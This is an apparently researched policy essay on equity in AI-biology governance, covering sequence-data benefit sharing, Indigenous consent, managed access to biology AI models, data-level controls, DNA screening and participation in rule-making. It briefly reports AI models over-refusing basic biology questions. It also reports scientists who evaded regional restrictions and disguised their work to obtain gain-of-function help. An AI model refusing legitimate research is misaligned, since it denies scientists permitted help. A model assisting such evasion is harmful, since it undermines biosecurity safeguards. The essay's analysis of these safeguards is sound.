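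KEI's plan also has a political weakness. The governments with the most leverage over manufacturers are those with the largest markets, and they have the least to gain from sending doses abroad. A rich country seems very unlikely to refuse to approve a vaccine during a pandemic because its maker hadn't signed with WHO. The rule would have to apply before the emergency, so that companies had already signed.

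KEI probably has the better argument about manufacturers, and Pakistan probably has the better one about the countries that supply pathogens. The two approaches are compatible, because Love objects to relying solely on proof that a company used a particular sample or sequence. Access contracts could remain, with a rule on sales to cover companies that avoided them.

### The Cali Fund

Outside the pandemic talks, countries have already tried the common-fund approach. The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which also deals with synthetic biology, created the Cali Fund at COP16, their 2024 meeting in Colombia. The fund is meant to collect money from companies that benefit from digital sequence information and use it to protect nature and support the communities that look after it.

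The fund asks for 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. These amounts are equal at a 10% profit margin, so a company with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in profit would pay $1 million either way. Companies don't have to show which sequences they used, and nobody has to trace them.

It doesn't have to pay either. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that the fund's designers had mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year. By October 2026, about 20 months after it opened, the fund had received $7,085 from three companies:

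| Company | Country | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Prozomix | United Kingdom | $5,000 |
| E-BIOM | Belgium | $1,085 |
| TierraViva AI | United Kingdom | $1,000 |

Two others had pledged a further $3,571. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, says a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Governments could require companies to pay by law, but according to Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, none has done so or is discussing it.

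Companies also say they worry about how the fund will spend the money, and about paying twice if a country doesn't accept the fund's certificate as proof of payment. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations says the fund overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how drug companies use sequence data. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, found documents in which the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The concern about paying twice is fair and governments could fix it, but it doesn't explain why the entire industry has given almost nothing.

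The 2024 decision covers AI companies, at least on paper. Its list of sectors includes technical services related to sequence data, explicitly including AI, though news reports usually name drug, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding companies. How much an AI company should pay is less clear. Many biology start-ups make no profit, so they would owe nothing if they paid 1% of profit, even if their models were trained on every public database. A developer of general-purpose models with $10 billion in revenue and no profit could owe $10 million or zero, depending on whether it chose to pay based on revenue or profit. Most of the technology giants that Thomas lists are American, and the United States has never joined the convention.

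### What countries decided in October 2026

The convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, for COP17. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts, and describes the fund as nearly empty. The meeting president's draft decision on sequence data, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the same "indicative" rates and sets up a working group to develop the system. It also supports a trial of annual certificates for companies that pay, and asks governments what it would take to recognise the certificates in national law.

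Two other provisions in the draft could matter for AI. The first asks for views on what "direct and indirect use" of sequence data means. Training a model on a database looks like direct use, while paying to use someone else's trained model might be indirect use or not count at all. The second asks about charging by product or service instead of on a company's whole income. If biology brought in only 1% of the revenue of the general-purpose developer above, charging 0.1% on that part alone would reduce its payment from $10 million to $100,000.

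The question of payment will go to the next full meeting, in Ecuador in 2028. Until then, the draft would let the steering committee hand out money only if the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it held in October.

Half of any money would go to developing countries and countries moving towards market economies. The draft would divide 70% of that half according to a biodiversity index, 20% equally and 10% according to income. This makes sense for a nature fund, but a poor country with weak hospitals and few rare species would get little. The other half would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, with 90% of it reserved for those outside developed countries.

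Reserving money for communities doesn't settle who controls it. The draft allows payments through national governments, directly to institutions that the communities choose, or both, in line with each country's laws. A government on poor terms with its Indigenous population could therefore insist on handling the money itself. *More biodiversity funding is reaching Indigenous communities* (Chauhan, 2026) describes the same struggle in other conservation funding, where Indigenous projects are receiving more money but communities are still pressing for direct access and a say in how to spend it.

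### Indigenous data and the right to refuse

Some communities care more about control than payment. The Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, had very high rates of diabetes. In 1990, members began giving blood to researchers from Arizona State University, hoping to learn why. The consent form they signed referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders.

Years later, a Havasupai woman, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's presentation at the university and learned that researchers had used the blood for other work. Their studies covered schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai's account that they come from the canyon. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the broad consent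 form had been enough.

Consent forms leave the decision to each person who gives blood. But a study of a small tribe's ancestry or mental illness produces information about every member, including those who never took part. Free, prior and informed consent is a community's right to agree to or refuse an activity before it begins, without pressure and with full information. It would have required the researchers to ask the tribe again before studying a new subject.

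The CARE principles apply a similar idea to data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and their allies, published them in 2019. The letters stand for:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should be able to decide how others use it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should show how their work supports Indigenous peoples.
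- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from collection to reuse.

The alliance wrote the CARE principles partly in response to an earlier set, called FAIR, under which scientists should make data easy to find, access, combine and reuse. FAIR suits AI developers well, since they want as much data as possible in a standard format, but it doesn't address whether the people the data came from would object. Scientists can follow both sets of principles, for example by publishing a description of a dataset while a tribal committee decides who may use it. But CARE isn't law, and a developer who downloads an old public dataset may never learn that it includes a community's genetic data.

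Refusing to contribute also puts a community at a disadvantage. If its DNA is not in the databases, software will be worse at telling its members' harmless variants from dangerous ones, as with Population B earlier. Researchers sometimes use this as an argument for asking communities to contribute. The argument is stronger when the community gets working diagnostic tools in return. A tribe that once gave blood for diabetes research and got studies of its ancestry has good reason to want that promise in writing.

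AI also makes it more important to ask for permission early. The Havasupai could take back their blood because it was still in a freezer. If a developer trains a model on a community's sequences, deleting the files afterwards doesn't remove what the model has learned. The developer would normally have to retrain it without those sequences, and if the model was open, other people would still have their copies.

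## Can safety measures themselves be unfair?

A scientist whose country supplied data for an AI model may be unable to use the finished model. They may also struggle to get pathogen data, order DNA or win a US research grant. Often this is because governments and companies restrict access to make attacks and accidents less likely. If the restrictions work, they protect people everywhere, but the paperwork, delays and refusals fall mostly on researchers, some of whom are much better placed to cope than others.

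### Managed access to AI models

Managed access means giving a tool or dataset only to users who pass checks, with more checks for riskier capabilities. Anthropic began with a cruder version when it released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 and deliberately blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. A smaller AI system called a classifier checks each question and sends it to a less capable model if the subject looks risky. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities unavailable elsewhere, and that harmful biology is often hard to tell from useful biology. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

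In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter, and the number of redirected biology questions fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so a virologist may be no better off. For example, if 900 of every 1,000 redirected questions were about everyday health and 100 were about virology, letting through 850 of the everyday ones would cut the total by 85% while every virology question was still redirected.

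A filter on virology can burden some countries more than others even if it applies the same rules everywhere. Dengue, Lassa fever and Ebola mostly affect poorer tropical countries, and a research institute there may spend much of its time on viruses that the filter flags as risky.

Trusted-access programmes place fewer restrictions on approved users, but approval isn't equally available. Anthropic offers vetted life scientists Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In September 2026, only a set of US organisations had access, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company said it was working with the US government to admit more users, including some abroad. Until then, a virologist in Ghana could not use the model, even if their laboratory was well run.

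OpenAI's conditions concern institutions more than countries, and its terms don't list which countries are eligible. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity and to have a way to report misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain legal costs if its use breaks the terms.

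OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-science model, in April 2026 for selected enterprise customers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants need "enterprise-grade security systems" and a government ID check, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, which apply through their account representative. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers".

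A drug company probably has a compliance department that can meet these conditions. A university laboratory with six staff may have to write the policies from scratch and may have no account representative to ask. Identity documents are probably a smaller obstacle, because Anthropic accepts photo ID from most countries, though an organisation also needs a business registration number.

It is hard to establish whether companies turn away researchers who work on locally common diseases, because much of the evidence on refusals is anecdotal. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about clinical metagenomics, which identifies infections by sequencing genetic material from a patient's sample. An earlier Opus model had refused a basic question about DNA structure in the same week that it freely discussed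 the genomes of dangerous viruses. Such inconsistent filters could frustrate biologists anywhere, but losing help with diagnosis would matter most where expert colleagues are scarce.

Anthropic's report on possible weapons-related use bears more directly on whether safety measures can be unfair. The company identified about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). One of the five cases Anthropic described involved a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus common in the tropics. The users in these cases were working scientists who had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic couldn't tell whether they meant harm.

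That is weak evidence of unfairness to tropical medicine, because the application was for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities and deserves close scrutiny in any country. Approval or refusal rates by country or disease would be much better evidence, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish them.

### Limits on pathogen data

Another approach is to restrict the data that developers use to train biological AI models. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this kind around the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Despite the similar name, they don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels.

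| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
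| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Advance screening |

The rules would apply only to new data. Some evidence suggests they could work. Two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. But some models can predict a virus's fitness from its sequence alone, without the more detailed data that the upper levels cover, so Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels may need revising. A model trained on less viral data may also be less useful for designing vaccines and treatments, which would be a loss for countries where viral diseases are common.

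Even BDL-1 would affect routine work in those countries, because it includes ordinary sequences from new samples of dengue or Lassa virus. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak", so that scientists could share data quickly. The exemption is valuable, but it suits a sudden epidemic better than a disease that returns every year. Somebody would have to decide whether 300 cases of Lassa fever in a poor district count as significant.

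At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. As in the Africa Group's federated model, they would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. But an independent US board would write the rules, and other countries would ideally adopt similar ones. If a country sent a virus abroad for analysis, its own scientists could therefore need foreign permission to use the results.

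Bloomfield and colleagues admit that these secure environments are expensive, especially those with enough computing power to train AI. They want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform, with usage fees helping to fund its operation. Even modest fees could exclude a laboratory that has no budget for them.

Nobody has put BDLs into practice, so there is no direct evidence of how much of a burden they would be. The proposal's closest comparison is with the committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that decide who may use human genetic data. These committees can take months to answer, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are almost impossible to appeal. A wealthy laboratory can work on something else while it waits, but a visiting researcher with a one-year grant may run out of time.

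### Checks on DNA orders

Synthesis screening comes later, when someone tries to turn a digital design into physical DNA. The manufacturer compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If it finds an alarming match, it asks questions about the order and sometimes refuses it.

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) calls on governments to set screening policies that also cover makers of desktop DNA printers. INHR organises talks between experts from rival powers, and groups in China, India, Russia, Guinea and several Western countries endorsed its recommendations. This is good evidence that screening has support outside rich countries. But only one of the endorsing groups is African, and the recommendations don't discuss what screening would cost laboratories in poorer countries.

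The same customer check can burden a small laboratory more than a large one. Verifying a new customer takes roughly the same effort whatever the order is worth. If it costs $100, that is 0.2% of the yearly DNA budget of a laboratory that spends $50,000, but 20% for one that spends $500. The supplier might absorb the cost, pass it on or turn away small customers in unfamiliar countries. Banks subject to money-laundering rules have similarly closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that seemed risky and earned them little.

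Laboratories that study dangerous local diseases may also have their DNA orders flagged more often. A team developing a test for Lassa fever has good reason to order DNA that matches part of the Lassa virus, while a team studying baker's yeast rarely needs sequences that would be flagged.

Nobody appears to have measured how much delay or cost screening causes in low- and middle-income countries. African scientists have long complained of high prices and long waits for laboratory supplies, but shipping, customs and local middlemen all contribute. If screening accounts for one day of a six-week wait, faster customs clearance would help far more than looser screening. The complaint that screening is unfair is much stronger if it accounts for three of those weeks.

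The case for screening is still strong. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary on the blocked Claude accounts, lists gaps in DNA screening alongside gaps in AI rules and in US oversight of risky research. A gap in screening anywhere matters because DNA is easy to ship. Exempting poorer countries from screening would reduce the burden on their laboratories but also give an attacker an obvious place to order from.

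### Limits by country

A government can exclude everyone in a country instead of checking each laboratory. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to end US funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also covered other biological research there that could reasonably threaten public health or security.

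The order could protect people who live near poorly supervised laboratories. Few laboratories in poorer countries do gain-of-function work, so a narrow reading of the order would probably burden few scientists there. A broad reading could affect many more, because most African countries lack formal oversight of dual-use research. The burden would depend largely on whether US officials judged a country's laws or each laboratory.

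Four days before the order, NIH announced that it would stop issuing grants that passed money to foreign partners until it had a new system for tracking the funds. It cited national security and financial oversight. The pause applied equally to research on high blood pressure and on dangerous viruses, which makes it hard to defend as a biosafety measure.

In April 2025, NIH also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access databases, which hold sensitive genetic and health information. The stated aim was to protect Americans' data, which is only loosely related to preventing outbreaks. A children's cancer researcher in Havana lost access regardless of how carefully their hospital handled data.

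AI models have also been subject to country limits. In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about cybersecurity rather than biology, as ERP Today's *life sciences AI* notes. Anthropic could not immediately verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models for everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. The government lifted the ban within weeks, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

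Americans also lost access, so they had a reason to want the ban lifted quickly. With better identity checks, a future ban might affect only foreign users, who have no vote in the United States and much less influence over its government.

### Who gains most from prevention?

A serious counterargument to these objections is that if poorer populations would suffer most from an outbreak, they also have the most to gain from preventing one. A measure can therefore benefit a country's people even when it burdens its scientists. Scientists are a small and fairly privileged group, and they naturally notice a refused application more than an outbreak that never happened. Delayed projects can also usually restart, while deaths in a pandemic are permanent.

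The two hypothetical regions from earlier show how strong this argument can be. A safety measure that cut the chance of an outbreak by a fifth would prevent 5 of the 25 expected deaths per million people each year in Region A and 10 of the 50 in Region B.

Region A, where new medicines save 100 lives per million, should reject the measure if it would remove more than 5% of that benefit. Region B, where they save only 10 per million, would be no worse off overall even if the measure removed the entire benefit. On these figures, Region B's people should want stricter rules than Region A's, and a campaign to exempt their scientists from safety rules could harm them.

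The argument is weaker if the scientists help defend the country against outbreaks. Local laboratories identify new variants, develop tests and warn hospitals. If restrictions slowed that work enough to raise the share of people infected in Region B from 50% to 60%, expected deaths would be 0.008 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 48 per million. The measure would then save only 2 lives per million instead of 10. If the share infected rose above 62.5%, the measure would cause more deaths than it prevented.

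It also matters whether a fairer version of the measure would work nearly as well. Excluding every scientist in Region B might reduce the yearly chance of an outbreak to 0.8%, while admitting those who passed a careful check might reduce it to 0.81%. The difference is half a death per million people each year in Region B. If the admitted scientists' work saved more lives than that, the region would be better off with the checks than with the ban.

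The counterargument therefore justifies effective prevention, but not every burden that comes with it. To know which side is right about a particular measure, researchers would need to find out:

- How much the measure reduces the chance of serious harm, given what people can already get elsewhere.
- How often it stops legitimate work, and how long approval takes, by country, type of institution and disease. This has to include scientists who never applied because they expected a refusal.
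- Whether the lost or delayed work would have improved diagnosis, treatment or the response to outbreaks.
- How much protection a less burdensome version would give up.

The second item should be the easiest. A developer could take several hundred harmless questions about influenza, rewrite them for dengue and Lassa fever, and compare how often its model refused questions in each set. DNA synthesis companies could publish waiting times by region without identifying their customers.

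The first item is harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have mostly tested the versions of models that ordinary users get, and have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. It recommends testing those programmes for biological risk and reporting how well safeguards perform. Without such tests, a company can't say how much danger it would add by admitting more laboratories, and critics can't show that admitting them would be safe.

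### Ways to reduce the burden

A regional verification body could check a laboratory once and issue a certificate that AI companies, data holders and DNA makers all accepted. If 200 laboratories each deal with ten suppliers, separate checks would require 2,000 reviews, while a shared certificate would require 200. Reviewers who know the region would also be better at telling a small but genuine institute from a front company.

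One careless or corrupt reviewer could give the wrong person access to several suppliers at once. Suppliers would need to audit the certifying body and keep the power to suspend a certificate. The body would also need staff who understand both AI and biology, and African biosafety bodies currently have few. It seems reasonable to ask the companies and governments that want the checks to pay for training those staff.

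Fee waivers already exist for some tools. OpenAI covers access costs for selected developers working on pandemic preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories in October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers 10,000 free or discounted places to academic and non-profit scientists worldwide.

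However, free places don't remove the other barriers. Anthropic's offer still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus-class models. A poor laboratory may also have to spend more on the security systems and staff it needs to qualify than on the subscription. A waiver would do more good if it also covered those costs, usage fees for secure data platforms, and any charge for customer checks on DNA orders.

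Appeals are mostly missing. OpenAI can end an organisation's trusted access "in its sole discretion", and its terms set out no appeal process. Anthropic's decisions on free research credits, which include a biosecurity assessment, are "final and binding". Bloomfield and colleagues, by contrast, want guaranteed deadlines for decisions about data and appeals to an independent body. Deadlines matter because an unanswered application has the same effect as a refusal. An appeal body could hear sensitive evidence in private and give the applicant a general reason, so that the explanation doesn't help anyone defeat the checks.

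Access rules could also depend on a laboratory's safeguards instead of its country. A laboratory in Accra with trained staff, secure computers and a sound research plan would then qualify ahead of a careless one in California. This would be fairer and probably safer, because a careless laboratory is a risk in any country.

Nationality sometimes matters. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, and such a state could force even a well-run laboratory to hand over its knowledge. That is a reason for special rules in a few countries, but it doesn't justify excluding most of the world until a company expands its programme.

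Criteria based on safeguards could still exclude the same people if only rich laboratories can afford to meet them. One remedy is to let a small laboratory work through a certified regional centre, which would provide secure computers and supervise the riskier projects. The laboratory's scientists could then start their research while building their own safeguards.

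## Which countries and groups take part in making the rules?

The people who decide which laboratories can use a powerful AI model mostly work for companies and governments in a few rich countries. Bodies that are much more open, such as the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), have little power over AI developers. Almost every government belongs to the CBD, and Indigenous representatives can speak at its meetings.

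The table runs roughly from the most closed body to the most open:

| Where people make rules | Who takes part | Who decides | What affected communities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Company staff and advisers they choose | Company leaders | Nothing by right |
| Expert forums | Specialists whom the organisers invite | Nobody, since forums only advise | Attend if invited |
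| National laws | Politicians, officials, lobbyists and voters | The national government | Vote and lobby in their own country |
| AI summits | Governments, companies and groups that the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | Depends on the host |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 countries | Those countries, by consensus | Speak through non-profit groups |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI | 40 experts on the panel, all UN members in the dialogue | Neither makes binding rules | Contribute to the dialogue |
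| Convention on Biological Diversity | 196 members, plus observers | The members, by consensus | Speak and propose wording |

### Companies, experts and governments

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. A framework describes which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group makes safety recommendations and company leaders decide whether to follow them, with oversight from the board. Companies ask outside biologists for advice, but people in a district with regular outbreaks of Lassa fever have no right to be asked.

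Expert forums include a few more people. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, for example, brings together AI developers, biosecurity specialists and policymakers from different regions. These forums can't make binding rules, but officials who need a rule quickly may well start from a proposal that experts have already worked out, so the people invited can have more influence than a forum's lack of formal power suggests.

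National laws have much more force, and voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but only their own. A law on AI models passed in Washington or Brussels can affect a laboratory in Accra whose staff have no vote in either place. Outsiders can sometimes comment on a draft. When the European Union prepared its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, 13 independent experts wrote the text and roughly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment. Responding to a long technical draft takes time and staff, which favours large organisations.

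The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. Members decide by consensus, so each has an equal say and can block a decision. Non-profit groups can make statements but have no part in decisions. The treaty has no inspectors. Countries spent six years negotiating a system to check compliance, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

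### The countries that took part in nothing

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI found that seven countries had taken part in all seven of the international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, and 118 had taken part in none. The initiatives included the OECD's and G20's AI principles, a European treaty, a G7 statement and declarations from the first two AI summits.

Only the G7's seven member countries could have taken part in all seven initiatives, so the number that did means less than it seems to. A more informative figure is the 118 countries that took part in none. They make up 61% of the UN's 193 members, and most of them are in the Global South. None of the initiatives was specifically about biology, so the figures show who was shaping AI rules in general.

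Participation has widened since then. About 60 countries signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, although the United States and Britain refused. The 2026 summit in New Delhi was the first in a developing country, and more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration. The same count today would probably find fewer than 118 countries left out entirely. But signing a declaration is a weak form of participation, particularly for a government that did little of the drafting.

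In August 2025, the UN General Assembly also set up a scientific panel to summarise the evidence on AI and a regular dialogue in which every government can take part. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals, and no more than two can have the same nationality.

These bodies give many governments their first regular place in international discussions of AI. But neither can require companies to do anything, and both cover only non-military uses. The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, voted against appointing the panel's members, so it may not pay much attention to the panel's findings.

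### How the biodiversity convention chose its topics

The Convention on Biological Diversity has done more than most of these bodies to connect AI, biology and unequal participation. Carbon Brief's *Interactive* (2026) counts 196 members, which negotiate the exact wording of each decision. The United States isn't a member. Observers, including Indigenous organisations, can propose wording, but it normally goes into the text only if a government supports it.

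In December 2022, the members set up a group of experts to scan for new developments in synthetic biology. The group's co-chairs, Primus-Ormond and Rabitz, in *Outcomes of the broad and regular horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment*, describe how it reduced a list of 54 topics to five. The experts first suggested which topics deserved attention, which left 37. They then gave each topic a mark from 1 to 1,000, based on its possible effects on the convention's goals, its relevance to member countries and its urgency. The organisers converted the marks into z-scores:

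*z = (mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how spread out the marks are. This conversion is usually meant to stop a generous marker from outweighing a strict one. If one expert gives three topics 900, 800 and 700, and another gives them 300, 200 and 100, standardising each expert's marks separately makes their preferences identical.

Seventeen topics scored above average. After more discussion, the experts stated their preferences again and chose five topics for detailed study. Three involved releasing engineered organisms or spreading vaccines among wild animals. The other two were the use of AI in synthetic biology and the unequal participation of developing countries.

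The experts ran out of time to assess the remaining 12 topics, including the biosecurity implications of synthetic biology and the growth of field tests outside the country of the developer or funder. Both topics matter to people who may bear risks from someone else's research. Primus-Ormond and Rabitz also mention problems with visas and resources, which can keep people out of a meeting even when they have a formal right to attend.

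### What the experts concluded

The CBD Secretariat's *Synthetic biology* (2024) sets out the experts' assessment of AI in early 2024. They thought AI could speed up work on proteins that break down plastic or replace fossil fuels, but that new proteins might persist in the environment and disrupt life in the soil. Substitutes for natural products could relieve pressure on wild species or undermine the people who use those species sustainably. The experts also warned that AI could make it easier for unskilled people to design dangerous biology, and that a few companies might control the data and models.

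The experts' most specific points were about gaps in existing rules. An international agreement on liability covers damage from modified living organisms, but not from products such as synthetic proteins. The agreement could apply if a company released an AI-designed microbe that damaged a fishery, but would not if the company released only an AI-designed protein that caused the same damage. The experts also noted that reviewers may be unable to explain why a model recommended a particular design, which makes the design's risks harder to assess.

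The experts concluded that developed countries lead research in synthetic biology and that developing countries depend on them for technology, knowledge and even risk assessment. Poorer countries may keep exporting raw materials because they can't develop products from their own genetic resources, and foreign companies may patent inventions without involving these countries. The experts thought this inequality was already driving biodiversity loss and financial insecurity. They listed plausible ways for that to happen, but their assessment doesn't measure how large the effects are.

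Most of the remedies the experts discussed were training, shared technology and cooperation. These would help a country assess a new product but would give it no control over whether a foreign company develops it. The experts came closer to addressing that lack of control when they recommended that decisions on synthetic biology draw on a process open to all affected groups, including Indigenous peoples, women and young people. They gave both fairness and caution as reasons.

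The assessment also shows how quickly this work goes out of date. Its two example chatbots were ChatGPT and Bard, and a footnote explains that Google renamed Bard after the experts' meeting.

### The argument over whether to continue

Governments disagreed about what should happen next. The CBD's members adopted a further decision on synthetic biology at COP16 in November 2024. Third World Network, an advocacy group, says there were concerted efforts to end the scanning process. In its account, the decision didn't explicitly continue the scanning but allowed a smaller assessment by a new expert group.

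That group met in 2026 and had trouble agreeing on what to study. In its report, the group said this was because it was unclear which technologies count as synthetic biology. The CBD's working definition covers technology that speeds up the understanding or design of genetic material, as well as changes to living things. That could include a model that designs proteins, and perhaps ordinary software for reading genes. The experts identified five priority areas but had time for preliminary work on only one, AI and computational biology.

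Campaigners on both sides of the debate over synthetic biology want more support for developing countries, but for different reasons. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) stresses the technology's benefits and calls for a strong plan to help countries explore them. Third World Network wants countries to assess harms as well, with the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities. It also wants the rules on experts' conflicts of interest to cover consultants. Both organisations are advocates, and a country that could do its own assessments would depend less on either.

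Government delegates met in Nairobi from 27 July to 1 August 2026 to draft a decision for COP17 in Yerevan. They left much of the draft in square brackets, which mark wording that countries haven't agreed on. The draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), includes options to set up another expert group, with AI as a likely subject, or to decide that a new group is "not necessary". Third World Network says delegates didn't have enough time to settle the main differences.

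### What the Indigenous forum proposed

The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity coordinates Indigenous representatives at the CBD's meetings. Five days before the Nairobi meeting, the forum (2026) proposed changes to an earlier version of the draft. That version listed five areas for further work, including AI and computational biology. The forum wanted to add a sixth, "social, economic and cultural impacts on Indigenous Peoples and local communities".

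The forum explained that many wild species are sacred to these communities, and that scientists know little about how engineered microbes or corals would affect native species. It also asked for precaution and for free, prior and informed consent.

The sixth item, social and cultural impacts, fit awkwardly with the other five, which are areas of technology that could each have such impacts. The forum also left unchanged a later line telling the new expert group to assess "the five areas", so governments could have accepted the addition without giving the experts a clear duty to study it. The idea behind the addition was still sound, because experts who studied only the technology might conclude that brewing a perfume ingredient protects wild plants, without noticing that Haitian vetiver growers would lose their income.

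The forum also asked for seats in the expert group for Indigenous peoples and local communities from seven sociocultural regions. The 2026 group included 16 experts from member countries and only one for all Indigenous peoples and local communities, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Synthetic biology* (2026). The earlier draft called for four experts per region in the next group, which would mean 20 if it used the UN's five regional groups. Adding seven community members would have brought the group to 27, with communities holding about a quarter of the seats. They would still not have had a vote, because expert groups only advise.

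The list of subjects that delegates sent to COP17 left out the forum's sixth item. Three of the original five technologies were also missing, so the omission wasn't necessarily a rejection of Indigenous concerns in particular. The paragraph on participation still included a commitment to support Indigenous peoples and local communities, but it didn't mention the seven regions.

Countries adopted a decision on synthetic biology at COP17. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) includes synthetic biology in a list of negotiated decisions, but the list doesn't show whether countries chose to set up a new expert group or whether they restored the forum's wording. The August draft is evidence of what countries were arguing about, not of the result.

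According to Paul (2026), in *COP17 Celebrates Indigenous Leaders Amid Demand for Greater Inclusion in Biodiversity Decisions*, Indigenous representatives in Yerevan joined negotiating groups and advised government delegates. The members also agreed to put into operation the permanent body on Indigenous peoples and local communities that they had created in 2024. CBD Alliance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), on behalf of a network of campaign groups, welcomed this but still called for communities to have "a real voice" in decisions about genetic sequence data.

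### Is it better to include everyone or act quickly?

Supporters of small groups can point to how slowly the CBD moves compared with AI companies, which release new models every few months. Almost four years passed between the CBD's decision to scan for new technology and the end of COP17. Under the Nairobi draft, a new expert group would report in time for COP18 in 2028. The draft also proposes a review of all the convention's work on synthetic biology since 2010, to inform decisions at COP19, which would be in 2030 if the meetings stay two years apart.

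A few governments could act much faster than a large group, and they might not need many others to take part. The 57 leading biological AI tools in RAND's index came from only 24 countries, and even fewer countries have companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

Small groups of countries have cooperated successfully on biological security before. In 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons, 15 countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls. They later added controls on dangerous biological agents and equipment, and the group now has more than 40 members. No worldwide treaty body has produced controls as detailed. But some developing countries have complained for decades that the controls restrict peaceful trade and that they had no part in writing them. Their resentment has made cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention harder.

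Supporters of wide participation reply that rules need to work everywhere, because someone turned away by one supplier can try another in a country outside the agreement. Governments are also more likely to enforce rules they helped write, and they can warn others about practical problems, such as a customer check that small laboratories can't afford. A small group of countries also can't do some tasks alone. For example, rich countries can't find a new virus in a country that refuses to share samples.

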